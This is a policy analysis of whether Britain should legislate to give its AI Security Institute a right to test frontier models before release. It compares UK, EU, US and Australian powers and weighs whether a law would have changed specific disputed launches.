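Labour's 2024 promise covered the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The government promised more in January 2025. In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations Clifford had written for ministers, it said it would put the institute on a statutory footing.

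That phrase can mean that an Act of Parliament establishes the institute in law, so that a later minister could not quietly close it, or that the Act gives the institute powers, such as a right to demand a model. ControlAI wanted the institute to have powers, as an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. Only establishing it in law would have protected its budget and staff but made no difference when a company refused.

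The government began drafting a bill to deal with the public-safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, but it never reached Parliament. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* calls the Data (Use and Access) Bill the last significant development. That was a data bill, and the two Houses fought over AI and copyright while debating it.

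By 2026 ministers were defending the voluntary system but had not ruled out a law. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He added that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWEEK. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute.

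Pressure for a law grew in September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new AI bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights, according to Mondaq. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for the institute. Lord Clement-Jones proposed another, which the government rejected, to let the state order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which he defined by its capacity to cause serious damage to national security. The bill had no government backing, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

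Narayan's own statements that autumn were ambiguous. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (quoted in Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

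John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated English law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the material's owners rather than a ban. Even if Narayan were right about copyright, a ban on training in Britain would not give the institute pre-deployment access, because developers train most of these models abroad and then sell them in Britain.

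On 12 October Narayan promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". The government announced the same day that it was "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Neither statement committed the government to a bill on access. In November Byrne's committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from the institute. Burnham's announcements at the end of the month focused on a new Cabinet committee on AI and on the international agreement he wanted from Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

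### The case for a law and the case against

The committee's main argument is that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable, with the institute supplying the evidence and the new regulator enforcing the decisions. Under the voluntary system the company decides, whatever the evidence. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or any action when the public testers and the company disagree about safety.

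A law would also treat competitors alike. A company that waits for the institute while its rivals launch loses ground to them. If every company selling in Britain had to wait, that would not happen in the British market, though it could still happen abroad.

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie argues for mandatory testing before deployment and suggests that the Seoul commitments, which most frontier companies have already accepted, could largely provide the content of a law. Basing a law on them would make it easier to pass, but it would not secure access. The Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and gives the British institute no particular role. If Parliament had copied it into law unchanged, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro as it did without breaking the part on testing.

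In his October speech, Narayan said that Parliament's laws to protect children in textile mills achieved little until 1833, when the government created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them. His example also supports the case for a law, perhaps more than he intended, because the inspectors had laws to enforce, while the institute's more than a hundred technical experts have no law to rely on if a company shuts them out.

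The case for keeping testing voluntary starts with its results, especially the months that OpenAI and Anthropic spent working with the institute on their safeguards in 2025. It would be difficult to require that kind of cooperation by law. A company might do only the minimum the law required, and the institute would then be sure of seeing every model, but perhaps in less depth than before.

ControlAI proposed making the institute itself a regulator. A serious objection is that engineers are less likely to show an unfinished product to people who can fine them for its faults. Byrne's committee tried to avoid the problem by giving the powers to a separate body. That would help, although the companies would still expect the institute's findings to reach the regulator.

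The government also argues that Britain's reach is limited. When it rejected the shutdown power in September, a spokesperson said that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against expecting much from a shutdown power, but a weaker one against a duty to share models, because the institute can learn what a model can do, and warn British hospitals and banks, even if the model stays on sale in every other country. Britain's limited reach becomes a problem again when a company refuses to share, since the obvious sanctions are to fine it or keep it out of the British market. The company might choose to leave, and British users would then lose the product.

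Any law would also fall mainly on American companies, and Britain depends on American goodwill. Business Standard reports that Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" when Burnham proposed common principles in September. Legal definitions may also date quickly. For example, a law written in 2024 might have covered chatbots but missed agents. The committee accepts that regulation will have to become more flexible, but companies have more room to argue about what flexible rules require.

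Regulators would also need money and staff. In 2024, MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee worried that British regulators had too few resources compared with the developers, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. A legal right to examine every model would help little if the institute could examine only a few properly.

### Powers elsewhere

The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2024 that the European Union and China were exceptions in choosing binding rules for advanced AI. The EU's AI Act puts duties on any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Article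 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses this access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Britain lacks these powers, but they don't secure a government test before release. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and attack them to find weaknesses, and developers can do much of that themselves. The Commission can evaluate models to check compliance and investigate serious risks, but companies don't have to hand over each new model and wait for a result. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Developers still have to consider the Commission before launch, because it could demand access to the model the next day.

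The EU met the same limit in September. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had waited months for Mythos 5 and did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the Commission, so this did not test the Commission's new powers, but it suggests that the EU's law had not yet led Anthropic to treat European testers as it treated American ones.

The American government has almost the opposite arrangement: its legal basis is weak but its practical influence is strong. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. The executive order of June 2026 also provides for previews that it calls voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to RUSI. Even so, American bodies reportedly received Mythos 5.1 before launch when nobody abroad did. Companies have good reason to volunteer, because the administration can restrict their exports and exclude them from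 military contracts, as the Pentagon had done to Anthropic.

The American arrangement therefore probably secures government testing before release for the models it covers, though the public cannot check which models those are. It depends on the president's policy, so this administration or a later one could drop it without asking Congress. It also gives allies no rights. US agencies go first, so the British institute may have to wait longer if the arrangement works well for Washington.

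Australia may become the closest parallel for Britain, since it too relies on models from abroad. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory requirements for frontier AI companies operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce this. A parliamentary committee then recommended that evaluators have "employee-like access" inside the companies. It suggested that companies training models offshore could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

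If Australia adopts that suggestion, a test by the British institute might count towards a company's duties under Australian law. American developers would then have a legal reason to work with the institute, which British law does not give them. So far the committee has only made recommendations, and the legislation has not been written.

| Government | Can it demand a model? | Penalty for refusing | Does this secure a government test before release? |
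|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | None | No |
| EU | Yes, for models on the European market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | No; the developer must test before release, and the Commission can check |
| US | No general duty; voluntary previews | No published fine, but the government controls exports and military contracts | Probably, for the models covered; not guaranteed by law |
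| Australia (announced, not in force) | Planned, for frontier companies operating there | The parliamentary committee recommends penalties | Depends on how the law defines the timing |

### Would a British law have changed the outcome?

Parliament could hardly have passed a law in time for the first disputed releases. Passing one takes about a year, and Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, so work would have had to start before the Bletchley summit, when the institute did not yet exist.

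A legal duty to give access would probably have helped with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both willing to share models later that year. A law that fixed the timetable and form of access would have settled many of the questions the two sides were still negotiating. But it might also have sent the institute more models than it could test, because it had so few researchers in early 2024. Companies could then fairly have complained if the wait for testing had delayed their launches.

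Meta would have been harder to compel. Its spokesperson argued that an American company should answer only to American rules, but a company that does business in Britain has to obey British law there. Although the government could have fined Meta, it could not have stopped people in Britain from downloading a model that Meta had published for the rest of the world. The law would therefore have had to deter Meta before publication.

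Gemini 2.5 Pro is the case in which a law would have helped most. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Google does enough business in Britain to take a British penalty seriously. Google had shared an earlier model with the institute before release, so it knew how, and there is no report that the US government objected. If the law had clearly required it, Google would very probably have given the institute the model before 25 March 2025.

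The law would have had to define "deployment" if it required testing before that point. Otherwise, Google could have argued that an experimental release did not count, and a court might have taken years to decide. Defining deployment as the first day the public could use the model would have ruled out that argument. Labour had been in office for less than nine months when Google released the model, so even if the government had introduced its promised bill immediately, the law might have come too late.

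By September 2026 Labour had had ample time to pass a law, more than two years. But a law might have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to organisations in the United States. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market, and a similar British law would not have covered a model that nobody in Britain could buy. Parliament could try to impose a wider duty covering any model capable of harming Britain, but it would struggle to enforce that duty if the company wasn't selling the model in Britain, because there would be no sales to block.

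A British law requiring access would, however, have covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna if British customers could use them from the first day. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have had a British legal duty that conflicted with a White House request. Because Washington had only made a request, the companies could have replied that they had to share the models in order to sell them in Britain, an excuse that a voluntary agreement could not give them.

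The companies could also have obeyed both governments by launching later in Britain. The institute would have received the models when the American review ended, and British customers would have waited for the results. This would have counted as testing before release in Britain, but it would have put British companies behind their American competitors for a few weeks. It would also have left British networks open to attack by anyone using the models from abroad in the meantime.

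The White House could have replaced the request with an order. An order like the export controls of June 2026 would have made it illegal for an American company to give a model to British testers. Parliament could then have punished the company for obeying American law, or kept its product out of Britain, but neither would have given the institute access to the model.
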